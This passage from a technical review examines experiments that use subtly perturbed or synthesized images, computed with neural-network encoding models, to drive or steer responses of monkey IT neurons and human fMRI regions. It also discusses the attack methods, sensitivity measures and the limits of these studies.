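Cowley and colleagues meant their changes to photographs to be visible. Guo and colleagues tested IT with much smaller changes, of the size that machine-learning researchers use to attack image classifiers. At 21 sites, they searched for the change within a given size limit that moved the firing rate most, and measured the effect of the strongest one they found. They then did the same for units of artificial networks. The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than units of a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units of robust networks.

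### A measure of sensitivity

For a photograph x and a size limit ε, the sensitivity of a site or unit is

s(x, ε) = max |r(x) − r(x + δ)|, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here r(x) is the average response to the photograph, δ is the change to its pixel values and ‖δ‖ is the l2 norm of that change. The absolute value makes a drop in firing count as much as a rise. Raising ε cannot lower s, because every change allowed under a smaller limit is also allowed under a larger one.

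For a neuron, s is measured in spikes per second, but a network unit's output has no fixed scale. Doubling the output and halving the weights the next layer applies to it would leave the network's labels unchanged. Guo and colleagues therefore divided s by the standard deviation of the site's or unit's responses to unaltered photographs. If a site's responses have a standard deviation of 40 spikes per second and a perturbation moves its rate from 100 to 140, its normalized sensitivity is 1. A network unit whose responses have a standard deviation of 0.3 gets the same score if its output shifts by 0.3.

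### Six days of attacks

The search for δ is a white-box attack when the target is a network unit, because it uses full knowledge of the target. Guo and colleagues had to use a gray-box attack on the neurons, with an encoding model as an approximation of them.

The experiment ran for six days. The researchers first fitted a model to the sites' responses to photographs. They used the model to find the perturbation of each photograph that would change the predicted response most, and showed the altered photographs to the monkey the next day. They then refitted the model with the new responses and repeated the cycle.

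Refitting matters because responses to ordinary photographs contain little information about the effect of a faint, deliberately chosen pattern. If the model wrongly predicts that such a pattern will excite a site, the attack will probably use it, and the recording will show the error. The refitted model then predicts a smaller effect for that pattern, so the next attack uses others. At ε = 1, attacks on the sixth day changed firing rates 2.7 times as much as those on the second day.

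If the researchers had stopped on the second day, the sites would have looked less than half as sensitive, and perhaps less sensitive than units of robust networks. Because the gain was so large, there is little reason to think the attacks had reached full strength by the sixth day.

### How small the changes were

In a 224-by-224 image, a perturbation of length ε changes the 150,528 pixel values, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, by a root-mean-square average of

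255 · ε / √150,528 ≈ 0.66 ε

The average change is about 0.7 gray levels for ε = 1, 1.6 for ε = 2.5 and 6.6 for ε = 10. Some pixels can change much more. If a perturbation affected only a tenth of the values, the average change among those would be 3.2 times larger, or about 2 levels at ε = 1 and 21 at ε = 10.

If the changes at ε = 1 follow a normal distribution, rounding them to the whole levels of an ordinary screen would leave about 55% of the photograph's pixel values unchanged.

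Guo and colleagues also tested whether people could detect the perturbations. At ε = 1, participants were correct 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This result doesn't extend to ε = 10, where the change is ten times as large. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025), a study of models that predict human brain scans, provides some evidence for sizes in between. In its pilot data, perturbations with ε = 5 were still below the threshold at which people noticed them. The threshold probably varies with the photograph, the display and the viewing time, so neither value is a general limit of human vision.

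### Photographs from non-preferred categories

To judge how large the effects were, Guo and colleagues took photographs from categories that a site did not prefer and perturbed them to raise its response. They then compared this response with the site's response to unaltered photographs from its preferred category. One neuron, for example, preferred pressure gauges but responded most strongly to perturbed pictures of dogs.

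At ε = 10, the perturbed photographs from non-preferred categories drove the sites to 310 Hz on average, 44% more than the 216 Hz produced by unaltered photographs from preferred categories. Average rates this high suggest that many of the sites pooled several cells.

The paper gives two values for the perturbation size at which the two kinds of photograph produce equal responses. The text gives just over 2.5 (an average change of about 1.6 gray levels), while a figure gives 4.0 ± 1.6 (about 2.6 gray levels). The difference could come from how the values were averaged. If a few sites need very large perturbations, the average of the individual thresholds will be higher than the perturbation size at which the average response crosses the target. Both values are below the ε = 5 that people failed to notice in McNeal and Ratan Murty's pilot.

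The 310 Hz result shows that a photograph's category is a poor guide to a site's response once someone has chosen the pixel changes to target that site. It doesn't by itself show that the sites exceeded their natural response range, because 216 Hz is an average for preferred categories, and a site's best single photograph may have produced a much higher rate. The implications for perception are disputed. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022) argue in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)* that a visual system can be robust even if its individual neurons are not.

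### Why a gray-box attack gives only a lower bound

If an attack on the encoding model produces the perturbation δ*, the experiment measures |r(x) − r(x + δ*)|. Because δ* is one of many perturbations the limit allows, this value cannot exceed s(x, ε), apart from measurement noise. The two are equal only if δ* is the most effective perturbation for the real site. If the model is wrong about which pixel changes matter, part of δ* will have no effect on the site, and the measured sensitivity will be too low.

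A model can have this problem even if it accurately predicts responses to ordinary photographs. Wang, Prince and colleagues explain why with a simplified linear model in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (2026). Photographs vary a lot in some features and much less in others, particularly fine detail. If a feature hardly varies, its fitted weight can be badly wrong and barely affect predictions for photographs. But an attack changes the image in the direction of the weights, so the same error can put most of the perturbation into changes that have little effect on the neuron.

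The loss can be large. Suppose a site's response r equals a single feature, a, but the fitted model includes a second feature, b, and predicts a + 2b. The two features are uncorrelated, and across photographs a has a variance of 1 and b a variance of 0.01. The mistaken term adds only 0.04 to the variance of the predictions, so they still correlate at 0.98 with the true responses.

Suppose an attack can change the two features by a total length of 1. To raise the prediction as much as possible, it changes a by 1/√5 and b by 2/√5. The model predicts that the response will rise by √5, or about 2.2. It actually rises by only 1/√5, or about 0.45, because b has no effect on the site. Changing a alone by 1 would have raised the response by 1. The attack therefore reveals less than half of the site's true sensitivity, and the model overestimates the attack's effect fivefold.

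Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, found this gap between prediction and control in real neurons. They recorded from face-selective parts of IT in two monkeys and used the responses to 800 photographs to fit two models, one based on a standard ResNet-50 and the other on a robust version. Both models predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. They then chose five sites in each monkey and used each model to alter ten photographs. They made 11 versions of each photograph, with predicted responses ranging from below to above the response to the original.

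The next day, the recorded responses followed the intended levels much more closely for images from the robust model. The average correlation was 0.86 in one monkey and 0.71 in the other, compared with 0.47 and 0.31 for the standard model. The robust model mostly changed the contours of faces, while the standard one changed textures such as hair and fur. The team also made images for which one model predicted strong firing and the other predicted suppression. Only the robust model's predictions correlated positively with the recorded responses.

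The advantage extends beyond ResNet-50. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes the same kind of test with ten networks, on neurons in V3, V4 and the front part of IT in five monkeys. Most of the networks predicted responses to photographs about equally well, but photographs altered using the robust versions of ResNet and the vision transformer, a different type of network, consistently changed firing as intended.

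These experiments make it likely that an attack based on a standard ResNet-50 would have made the same IT sites look more robust than Guo's attack did. They don't show how much s would change with another model, because they did not use Guo's size limits.

McNeal and Ratan Murty applied Guo's measure to models of face-, body- and scene-selective areas in the human brain, using existing scans of four people. Models built on standard networks were highly sensitive even at ε = 1, and perturbations computed for one model often failed to affect the others. Fitting a model to brain data therefore doesn't remove the peculiar sensitivities of the underlying network. Neurons are unlikely to share these sensitivities, which may explain some of the wasted change.

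Errors in fitting can make a model fall short even when it has the right features. Gaziv and colleagues tested this in a simulation that used units from their own network in place of a monkey's neurons. They fitted a new readout to these units using as many images as there are in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. The ratio of intended to unintended changes in activity was still five times lower than the model predicted. This ratio isn't the same as s, but the simulation shows that the loss can be large even when the model and the "brain" share the same network.

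### Comparing neurons with network units

The white-box attacks on network units did not have these problems, so the experiment compares a weakened attack on neurons with nearly the strongest possible attack on networks. This bias supports Guo and colleagues' finding that IT sites are slightly more sensitive than robust units, because a better attack on the neurons would widen that gap. But it weakens the finding that the sites are ten times less sensitive than units of a standard ResNet-50, because part of that difference could be due to the attack missing perturbations that would have worked. It would be fairer to fit a model to noisy responses from the network units, attack the units through that model, and use as many images as in the monkey experiment.

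Normalization also affects the comparison, because dividing by the standard deviation can make selective units look more sensitive. For example, a unit with an output of 100 for 1% of photographs and zero for the rest has a standard deviation of about 10, so a perturbation that raises its output from 0 to 20 gives a sensitivity of 2. If another unit has an output of 100 for half of the photographs and zero for the other half, its standard deviation is 50, and the same change gives a sensitivity of only 0.4. If network units are more selective than pooled IT sites, normalization would exaggerate the networks' sensitivity relative to the neurons'.

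McNeal and Ratan Murty tried two ways of normalizing responses and found no significant effect on their results. However, the models they compared all predicted the same brain responses, so their scales were already similar. Comparing spikes per second with the output of an artificial unit is much harder.

The comparison also depends on the network layer, because units in different layers can differ in sensitivity. Researchers usually choose the layer that best predicts IT, but several neighboring layers may predict it almost equally well. Robust networks also differ from one another, since training with larger perturbations generally makes units less sensitive. A small difference between IT sites and robust units could disappear or reverse with another layer or another size of training perturbation, but a tenfold difference is less likely to.

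Noise can make the estimate of neural sensitivity too high or too low. Suppose a perturbation has no effect on a site that fires at 80 spikes per second. If each image is shown 40 times and spikes are counted in a 100-millisecond window, the two averages will differ by about 5 spikes per second by chance. Taking the absolute value prevents chance increases and decreases from canceling out. If the site's firing rate has a standard deviation of 40 spikes per second across photographs, this adds a false sensitivity of about 0.13, which matters most at small ε. Experimenters can avoid this bias by deciding in advance whether each perturbation should raise or lower firing and averaging the signed changes. Noise also inflates the standard deviation across photographs, which lowers the normalized sensitivity.

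Pooling several neurons at one electrode may hide some of their sensitivity, and network units are not pooled in this way. Suppose three cells are equally sensitive, but to unrelated pixel changes. The strongest perturbation for their summed activity then changes that sum √3 times as much as the strongest perturbation for one cell changes that cell's activity. If the cells' responses to ordinary photographs have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the sum is √6 times that of one cell. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the site a normalized sensitivity only about 71% of each cell's.

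The sample is also small. All 21 sites could fit on a single Utah array, and sites in the same animal are not independent evidence about monkeys in general. Recordings from other animals could easily change whether IT sites or robust units rank as more sensitive. The abstract's conclusion that the two are comparably sensitive is safer than the claim that neurons are slightly more sensitive.

### Comparisons with other experiments

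No other laboratory appears to have repeated Guo's full measurement of sensitivity at different perturbation sizes. The closest later experiment is by Gaziv and colleagues, from the same laboratory, who used the same robust ResNet-50. They worked with three monkeys and, in one experiment, altered 50 photographs to raise the firing of one of three example sites while keeping the others close to normal, which is a form of multi-site control.

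At two of these sites, the altered photographs evoked a higher average response than the best of the 50 originals (514 spikes per second against 294, and 252 against 223). This is stronger evidence than Guo's comparison of categories that responses can exceed a natural range, although responses at the third site stayed within it.

Gaziv and colleagues judged the changes nearly imperceptible by visual inspection, not by a detection test. Their search penalized unwanted effects on other sites instead of the size of δ, so their results are hard to place on Guo's ε scale. Their model also tended to overestimate how much firing would change, as expected for a gray-box attack. In preliminary work, attempts to lower firing generally had weaker effects than attempts to raise it. Guo's measure combines both directions, so a site's sensitivity may mostly reflect how easily its firing rises.

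An earlier study, *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2020), made larger changes to photographs of human faces so that face-selective IT neurons would respond to them as they do to monkey faces. The mean squared error of the changes, on the 0-to-255 scale, ranged from 200, which the researchers considered barely perceptible, to 800. These values correspond to average changes of about 14 and 28 gray levels. The table gives each study's changes as the equivalent ε for a 224-by-224 image.

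| Study | Area | Average change in gray levels | Equivalent ε | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | IT | 0.7 to 6.6 | 1 to 10 | At ε = 10, 310 Hz for non-preferred categories, against 216 Hz for unaltered preferred ones |
| Cowley and colleagues | V4 | About 10 | At least 15 | Firing up by 84% or down by 33% on average |
| Yuan and colleagues | IT | 14 to 28 | 21 to 43 | At most 21% of altered human faces classified as monkey faces |

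Yuan and colleagues trained a classifier on the neurons' responses to unaltered human and monkey faces, then applied it to the responses to altered faces to test whether they had changed category. At the largest size, 19% of human faces altered by a gray-box attack based on a model of 22 neurons were classified as monkey faces. The best method, at 21%, used a network trained to translate pictures of human faces into pictures of monkey faces. When the researchers turned that method's pixel changes upside down, the success rate was still 16%, so the effect did not depend much on placing the changes correctly. The same control gave at most 4% for the other methods.

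They also attacked a group of 14 artificial networks without using any neural data. The resulting images easily fooled the networks but had essentially no effect on how the monkey neurons classified the faces, even with the largest perturbations. This contrasts with Guo's results with much smaller perturbations, and suggests that a perturbation strongly affects neurons only if it is designed for them.

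The two IT studies also set very different goals. An attack on one site can use any image feature that affects it, regardless of how other neurons respond, whereas making the population respond as if to another kind of face requires shifting many neurons in the right combination. The difficulty also depended on the direction of the change. Simply blending each monkey picture with a similar human face succeeded in turning monkey faces into human faces up to 69% of the time.

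## Steering several neurons at once

Guo and colleagues' attacks only had to change one site's firing rate, so their effect on other sites didn't matter. Gaziv and colleagues set a harder goal. They chose a pattern of change across about ten IT sites, such as raising the firing rates of two and leaving the rest alone, and searched for subtle alterations to photographs that would produce it. Bashivan and colleagues had tried a special case of this in V4 with their one-hot images, which they built from noise to raise the firing rate of only one site.

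### Intended and unintended change

A graph can show the firing rates of two neurons, with the first neuron's rate on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis. Each photograph is a point whose coordinates are the two rates it produces. Altering the photograph moves the point, and an arrow from the old position to the new one shows how both rates changed. The experimenter chooses a target direction for this arrow. For example, an arrow pointing right means the first neuron fires more while the second's rate stays the same, and an arrow pointing diagonally up and to the right means both rates rise equally.

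Any arrow can be split into a part along the target direction, which is the intended change, and a part at right angles to it, which is the unintended change. Suppose an altered photograph raises the first neuron by 3 units and the second by 1. If the goal was to raise only the first neuron, the intended change is 3 and the unintended change is 1. If the goal was to raise both equally, the intended change is about 2.8, and there is an unintended change of about 1.4 because the first neuron rose more than the second.

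With n sites the graph has n dimensions, but the calculation is the same. Let Δ be the list of changes at the sites and û the target direction, written as a list of length 1. Gaziv and colleagues call the intended part directional modulation:

directional modulation = Δ · û

side effect = ‖Δ − (Δ · û)û‖ / √(n − 1)

Dividing the length of the unwanted change by √(n − 1) gives the typical change per remaining dimension. For example, if an image raises one of ten sites and shifts each of the other nine by 0.5, the unwanted change has a length of 1.5, and the side effect is 1.5/√9 = 0.5.

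### Why the responses are whitened first

Raw firing rates would make a poor scale for this. A site that ranges over 240 spikes per second would dominate one that ranges over 140, and many IT sites rise and fall together from one photograph to the next. The researchers therefore whitened the responses, which gives every direction the same spread across ordinary photographs. In a common form, the calculation is

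z = C^(−1/2) (r − μ)

where r lists the sites' rates, μ their averages over a set of photographs, and C the variances and covariances over the same set. One unit of z is the σ in which the results are expressed.

The scale counts a shift as larger when it produces an unusual combination of activity. If two sites have a correlation of 0.6, raising activity at both by one standard deviation counts as a shift of only 1.1σ, because photographs often raise or lower activity at both together. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amounts counts as 2.2σ, because photographs rarely do that.

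Whitening also changes what counts as a side effect. In the form above, a pure 1σ shift along the first site's axis raises that site by 0.95 standard deviations and its correlated partner by 0.32. The partner's rise doesn't count as unintended, although it would be a problem for someone who needed that neuron's activity to stay unchanged. C is also a rough estimate. For ten sites it contains 55 different numbers, and the researchers calculated it from recorded responses to about 50 photographs. Scaling each site separately changed little, which is reassuring for both reasons.

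### A search with a budget for side effects

To design a perturbation, the researchers ran projected gradient descent on the encoding model, with this quantity to minimize:

L(δ) = (1 − directional modulation / 1,000)² + 1,000,000 · max(0, side effect − b)

Both effects are the model's predictions for the altered photograph, in whitened units. The first term falls as the intended change grows. Its target of 1,000σ is unreachable, so the search always favors a larger change. The second term is zero until the predicted side effect exceeds the budget b, and then it rises steeply. Exceeding b by a millionth of a σ raises the second term by as much as the first could ever fall, so b is a nearly hard limit. A typical search took 5,000 steps.

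The budgets ranged from 0.1σ to 0.5σ. Gaziv and colleagues describe this as limiting the shift at each non-target site to between 5% and 25% of its operating range, taken as two standard deviations. The formula is looser because it limits the root-mean-square shift across those sites. With one target among ten sites and a budget of 0.5σ, one non-target site could shift by 1.5σ if the other eight didn't move.

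A larger budget allowed a larger intended effect. With a budget of zero, the search found no perturbation that worked. The researchers attribute this to correlations between sites, which make it hard to change one site's response without changing others, and estimate that even in the model the intended effect can be at most ten times the side effect. The search method may also be part of the reason. A photograph has over 150,000 pixel values and the model only about ten outputs, so there should be many tiny changes that affect one output and almost nothing else. But with a budget of zero, the steep penalty would make the search spend most of its steps undoing side effects.

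### Three example sites

Gaziv and colleagues carried out six experiments in three monkeys. On the first day, they recorded the responses used to fit the model and responses to another 1,000 photographs to check it. On the second day, they showed the perturbed photographs mixed in with the originals. Each monkey had two or three Utah arrays, but the researchers kept only sites that responded consistently to repeats of the same image, which left about ten per experiment. The models' average accuracy on new photographs, corrected for noise, ranged from 0.65 to 0.79 across the six experiments.

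The first experiment targeted one site at a time. For this one, the researchers also favored sites whose responses were not strongly correlated, which made the task easier. They give detailed results for three sites:

| Example site | Average shift | Rates for 50 original photographs (spikes per second) | Average rate for the altered photographs | Compared with the best original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
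| First | 5.4σ | 54 to 294 | 514 | 75% higher |
| Second | 3.8σ | 78 to 223 | 252 | 13% higher |
| Third | 3.5σ | 27 to 164 | 152 | 7% lower |

The comparison is strict because it sets the average for the altered photographs against the best original. The average was higher at the first two sites but not at the third, though some individual altered photographs there may have exceeded the best original.

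### Arbitrary directions

In the next four experiments, the researchers targeted combinations of sites. Each target direction was an equal rise in one to five of the ten whitened coordinates with no change in the others, which gives 637 possible directions. The researchers used the model and 50 photographs to estimate how far they could push activity in each direction within the side-effect budget. They called this distance the direction's availability, and it was very low for some directions.

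Across these experiments, the perturbed photographs shifted activity by an average of 2.7σ in the intended direction. If responses are normally distributed, a photograph that starts at the average and moves by 2.7σ ends up further in that direction than 99.7% of photographs, which fits the researchers' description of the resulting states as rarely observed. That photograph would exceed the most extreme one expected in a set of 50 (2.2σ) but not in a set of 640 (3.1σ), so it would fall outside the natural range only if that range were based on a small set of photographs.

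The choice of directions probably raised this average. In three of the four experiments, the researchers tested the eight most available directions and the two least available. In the fourth, they sampled ten directions evenly from the whole ranking. If each experiment contributed ten directions, 24 of the 40 were chosen because they were the most available. "Arbitrary" also has a narrow meaning here, because none of the 637 combinations involved raising some coordinates while lowering others.

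For single images, the intended change was 2.6 times the side effect. Noise inflates the measured side effect, so the researchers estimated how much noise added and subtracted that amount. An image that pushed activity in a random direction would give a ratio of about 1, so a ratio of 2.6 is clear evidence of control.

The steering is less precise than it sounds, because the side effect is an average per dimension. With ten sites there are nine unintended dimensions, and the side effects across them have a combined length three times that average, or about 1.15 times the intended change. The overall change in activity therefore points about 49 degrees away from its target, and slightly more than half of its squared length is unintended. With an average shift of 2.7σ, the ratio also implies a typical side effect of about 1σ, two to ten times what the search had allowed.

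### Averaging over images and simulated eye movements

The ratio rose to 4.9 to 1 when Gaziv and colleagues first averaged the changes over five to ten photographs perturbed for the same goal. Averaging preserves the intended change, which is in the same direction for every photograph, and partly cancels the side effects, which are in different directions. If the side effects were unrelated, averaging would reduce them by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2. The ratio improved by a factor of only 1.9, so the photographs must share some side effects, which averaging over more photographs would not remove.

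This could matter for brain areas that receive signals from IT. People and monkeys look at a new spot about every 200 milliseconds, so five to ten glances take one to two seconds. An area that combined its input over that time would form a more precise signal than any single image produces. The researchers did not record from such an area.

In the sixth experiment, they tested a simulated sequence of glances. They took large photographs with a smartphone and cut each into crops, chosen by hand to resemble the places where an animal might look. The monkey kept its eyes still while eight crops appeared in a fixed order, each for 180 milliseconds with a 20-millisecond gap. They perturbed every crop in a sequence toward the same goal.

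The researchers used the MIT logo as a target. Drawing it all at once, with one site per square, would have needed 91 sites, so they split it into 11 columns, treated each column as a target direction for six sites, and showed a separate sequence for each column. When they arranged the average changes in activity side by side, the logo was clearly recognizable. The typical shift was 2.9σ, not significantly different from the 3.2σ in the same test with the usual laboratory timing.

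The experiment shows that a quick succession of related images does not disrupt the effect. It didn't include real eye movements, which would put the image on a slightly different part of the retina each time, at moments the experimenter can't choose. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that augmented-reality glasses might one day deliver such perturbations. The researchers computed theirs in advance, but the glasses would have to predict or capture the next view and compute its perturbation before the wearer looked away.

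### One perturbation for every photograph

A fixed perturbation would avoid that problem. If a single faint pattern had the desired effect on any photograph, someone could compute it once and lay it over everything a person sees. Ordinary image classifiers have universal perturbations, single patterns that cause errors on a large share of images.

Gaziv and colleagues looked for one in their IT model. They optimized perturbations for 50 photographs together and added a penalty for differences between them:

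penalty = average of ‖δₖ − δ̄‖ / ‖δ̄‖

Here δₖ is the perturbation for photograph k and δ̄ is the average perturbation. As the weight on this penalty increased, the perturbations became more alike and the predicted shift shrank, eventually to nothing. In the model, then, precise control requires a separate perturbation for each image. This is plausible for IT, where a site may respond to the curve of a cheek or the outline of a paw. Strengthening such a feature means changing different pixels in each photograph.

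The monkeys never saw these fixed patterns, so the conclusion depends on the model. It also depends on the search's strict limit of 0.5σ on side effects, which ruled out any fixed pattern that disturbed many sites indiscriminately. Adversarial training may have made the network less sensitive to universal patterns too, and it isn't known whether IT neurons share this reduced sensitivity.

Tailoring edits to each image isn't enough either. The researchers applied seven standard Photoshop enhancements, many of which adjust to the contents of each picture. The model predicted that these would produce much smaller intended shifts in neural activity than its own perturbations, and generally larger side effects.

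### Raising and lowering activity

The researchers concentrated on raising activity because the model predicted weaker effects from trying to lower it. They compared the two for seven sites and ten photographs, with a side-effect budget of 0.1σ. The comparison used only predictions, so it doesn't measure how hard IT neurons are to suppress. The floor at zero spikes can't fully explain the weaker predicted suppression, since a linear readout can predict a negative firing rate. One possible cause is that the network's features cannot fall below zero. If a site's predicted activity comes mostly from features with positive weights, the search can reduce those features only to zero but can strengthen them a great deal.

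### Predicted and actual precision

The recorded effects were less precise than the model had predicted. Gaziv and colleagues offer three explanations, which could all be true. Each monkey's visual system may have peculiarities that no single network captures. The network may be a poor model of any monkey's ventral stream. Or the network's features may be suitable, but the researchers may have inaccurately fitted the readout from those features to the sites.

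Their simulation isolates the last explanation, fitting errors, because it replaced a monkey's neurons with network units and the model had exactly the right features. Fitting errors alone therefore caused the fivefold drop in the ratio of intended to unintended change, even though the ImageNet-sized fitting set was over 100 times larger than the one the real monkeys saw.

For real monkeys, the model's upper limit was below 10 to 1 and the measured ratio was 2.6 to 1, a shortfall of less than fourfold. Fitting errors alone could therefore explain the shortfall, though the simulation doesn't prove that they do. A real brain surely differs from ResNet-50 in ways that matter, but the simulation shows that the shortfall isn't direct evidence of those differences.

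The ratio of the intended shift to the side effect is especially sensitive to small prediction errors because the search drives the predicted side effect close to zero. If the model predicts an intended shift of 5σ and a side effect of 0.5σ, but the actual values are 3σ and 1.5σ, the intended shift is 40% smaller than predicted, while the ratio is five times smaller, at 2 instead of 10. To keep activity at nine sites unchanged, the search has to balance features that excite them against features that inhibit them, and any error in the model's weights upsets this balance.

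More photographs of the same kind seem unlikely to solve the problem. Showing a monkey all of ImageNet twice would take about 140 hours without breaks, and the simulation suggests that the result would still be far from the prediction. Wang and colleagues' theory of these errors also predicts which weights will be worst, based on the number of images, the number of features and the noise in the recordings. They also report that some models that fail to control neurons can still be used to predict which images made by other models will succeed. An experimenter could therefore design perturbations with one model and use another to discard those that seem unlikely to work.

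The fitting method may also need to change. Prince and colleagues plan to compare penalties on the weights and ways of combining features, to see how each affects control. Another option is to refit the model to responses to perturbed images, as Guo and colleagues did. Gaziv and colleagues tested their perturbations after a single round of fitting.

Using a robust network probably prevented worse errors. McNeal and Ratan Murty tested a version of ResNet-50 trained to match pictures with captions. An image predicted to produce a strong brain response dropped far down the model's ranking after an imperceptible change. In a network like that, a search for images that produce the desired responses at ten sites at once would find many such misleading changes.

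### From ten sites to millions of neurons

IT contains roughly 10 million neurons. If each electrode picks up three cells, ten sites cover about 30 of them. The search limited side effects only at these sites, so the activity of almost all the other neurons could change freely, and nobody recorded it.

Neurons in IT are correlated, so their activity has fewer independent dimensions than there are cells, though Gaziv and colleagues cite estimates of at least 1,000. Suppose an image shifts activity by 2.7σ in the target direction and by 1σ in each of 999 others. The ratio of the target shift to each other shift would be about the same as in the experiment, but the intended change would make up less than 1% of the total squared change, compared with about 43% for ten sites. A downstream area that responded only to the target direction would still receive a strong signal, but one that responded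 to a broad mixture of IT activity might barely respond to the intended change. The researchers limit their claim to small populations and call for tests of how the method scales.

Later work has not yet filled this gap. *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex*, an October 2026 Kempner Institute post by Prince, Wang and their colleagues, describes sets of images that models predicted would drive a neuron at 11 different rates, some far beyond its normal range. The aim was to compare models one neuron at a time. In the group's earlier tests, which Wang described in 2025, the correlation between intended and actual activity exceeded 0.8 at some sites, but this doesn't show what happened at neighboring sites. No follow-up to Gaziv's experiment with a much larger population appears to have been published by December 2026.

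Electrical stimulation can also steer a population of neurons. *Control of cortical population activity with patterned microstimulation* (2026) introduces a system that delivers random sequences of weak pulses through some electrodes in a monkey's prefrontal cortex and records how the surrounding activity changes. From these data it estimates which population states the pulses can reach, then computes a sequence that should produce a chosen state. In a simple linear version, the change in activity is Gu, where u lists the pulses and G is a matrix estimated from the recordings, so the pulses can produce only changes that equal Gu for some u. Gaziv's availability scores play a similar role for images, but the limits there come from the visual system and the model rather than the position of the electrodes.

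Gaziv and colleagues call steering with images noninvasive because it doesn't require electrical current in the brain. But they still needed implanted electrodes to fit the model, and they fitted a separate model for each experiment. These experiments didn't test whether a model fitted to some monkeys could steer the neurons of another monkey without recordings from that animal.

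## Tests on people: brain scans and perceptual judgments

Researchers have computed images from some volunteers' brain scans and shown them to other people to test whether their effects transfer between individuals. The images raised activity in most of the regions they targeted, but no image has clearly driven its target region harder than the best photographs do. Other experiments measured what people reported seeing rather than their brain activity.

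### What a brain scanner measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen rather than neurons' spikes. When neurons in a patch of cortex become more active, oxygen-rich blood flows in over the next few seconds and changes the magnetic signal from that spot. The scanner divides the brain into small boxes called voxels and gives one value for each. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (Shinkle and Lescroart, 2025) used voxels of 3.2 by 3.2 by 2.6 millimeters. A cubic millimeter of human cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons, so one such voxel can hold several hundred thousand, while an electrode in the monkey experiments probably picked up two or three.

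Researchers often go further and average all the voxels in a region. Even if an optimized image produced a stronger average signal than any photograph, that wouldn't show that any single neuron had responded outside its natural range, as with spikes pooled at one electrode.

The signal can also fall below zero, because researchers measure it relative to a baseline, such as a gray screen. This leaves more room to detect a drop than a spike count does, but the scan cannot show whether any neurons fell silent.

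### Images for voxels and regions

Shinkle and Lescroart applied gradient ascent, the method that Bashivan's team used in monkey V4, to fMRI. They fitted their model to scans of six people who had watched two hours of movie clips. For each frame, they took features from 21 layers of Inception V3, a network trained to label photographs, and shrank each layer's output to about 5,000 numbers. This gave roughly 78,000 features, but two hours of scanning at one time point every two seconds provides only about 3,600 time points. They therefore used ridge regression, which penalizes large weights.

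To synthesize an image, they started from plain gray and took 2,500 steps, cropping and rotating the image slightly at random each time so that the pattern would work without exact alignment. The search maximized this score, up to a constant factor:

score = (zₜ − z̄) · φ(x)

Here φ(x) lists the features of image x, and zₜ lists the target region's weights, rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The list z̄ averages these rescaled weights over the study's five regions. An image that raises the rescaled prediction equally for every region scores zero. The search therefore selected images with a high predicted response in the target region relative to the others, which may not be the images that activate that region most strongly.

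The team also synthesized images for single voxels, using the average over the whole cortex as z̄. The results matched what was already known about each area. Images for voxels in V2, the area next to V1, had high-contrast patches in the part of the view that each voxel covers. Images for face-selective voxels had eyes and mouths, and those for scene-selective voxels had buildings and streets. Images for some voxels just behind a known scene area had body-like shapes, which would be a new finding. But the researchers showed people in the scanner only the images made for whole regions, so the single-voxel results are still predictions.

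The five regions were V3, an early visual area; the lateral occipital area (LO), which responds to objects; the fusiform face area (FFA); the extrastriate body area (EBA); and the retrosplenial complex (RSC), which responds to scenes. In each of two people, four of the five regions responded more to the images optimized for them than to those optimized for any other region. If the images made no difference and the regions were independent, at least four regions would show this pattern in a given person less than 1% of the time. The differences for individual regions were less certain. They were statistically significant for EBA, FFA and RSC in one person, but only for FFA in the other.

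For the transfer test, Shinkle and Lescroart averaged the predicted responses of four people, synthesized new images and showed them to four others. Again, four of the five regions (all but LO) responded most to the images made for them. The difference was significant in V3, EBA and FFA but not in RSC, and the responses were about as strong as in the first test. The images must therefore have captured preferences that people share.

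Shinkle and Lescroart compared synthetic images only with one another. An ordinary photograph of a face might have driven the FFA just as strongly.

### Comparisons with the best photographs

Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023), in *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, had already made this comparison. Their method, NeuroGen, connects an encoding model to BigGAN-deep, a version of the generator that produces realistic objects. The encoding models were built from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public collection of brain scans of eight people who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs.

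The team averaged the eight people's models and chose three targets: FFA1 (part of the FFA), EBA, and VWFA1 (which responds to written words). For each target, they selected the 40 photographs with the highest predicted responses out of 72,000 and synthesized 40 images to produce high predicted responses. They also prepared photographs and synthetic images with average predicted responses, then scanned six new people.

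In all three target regions, the images meant to produce strong responses produced stronger ones than the average images did. FFA1 and EBA showed no significant difference between the synthetic images and the best photographs, while VWFA1 responded more strongly to the photographs. The generator's trouble with text may explain the VWFA1 result, since it produced speedometers and bottles with illegible text, while the photographs included readable road signs.

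The synthetic images produced stronger responses than the photographs in two regions that were not targets, a face area near the front of the temporal lobe and a second body area. But the researchers had selected the photographs for FFA1 and EBA, and in these two other regions the photographs did not produce significantly more activity than average ones. Photographs selected for these regions might have matched the synthetic images. Across all 14 regions analyzed, synthetic images produced significantly stronger responses in two, and photographs did in three.

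Gu and colleagues used the first session's scans to build a personal model of FFA1 for each participant. In a second session, they showed participants synthetic images made for them and images made for others. A person's own images had no significant advantage in FFA1, but they had a significant advantage in three later face regions, which the researchers had not targeted. Photographs selected with the personal models had no advantage over those selected for other people in any face region.

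Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroVolve*, targeted the amygdala, a deep brain structure involved in emotion. They started from 65 photographs with predicted responses near zero and used a diffusion model, another type of image generator, to make two versions of each. The versions meant to raise activity mostly showed faces with strong expressions, such as open-mouthed smiles, while those meant to lower it showed buildings and vehicles.

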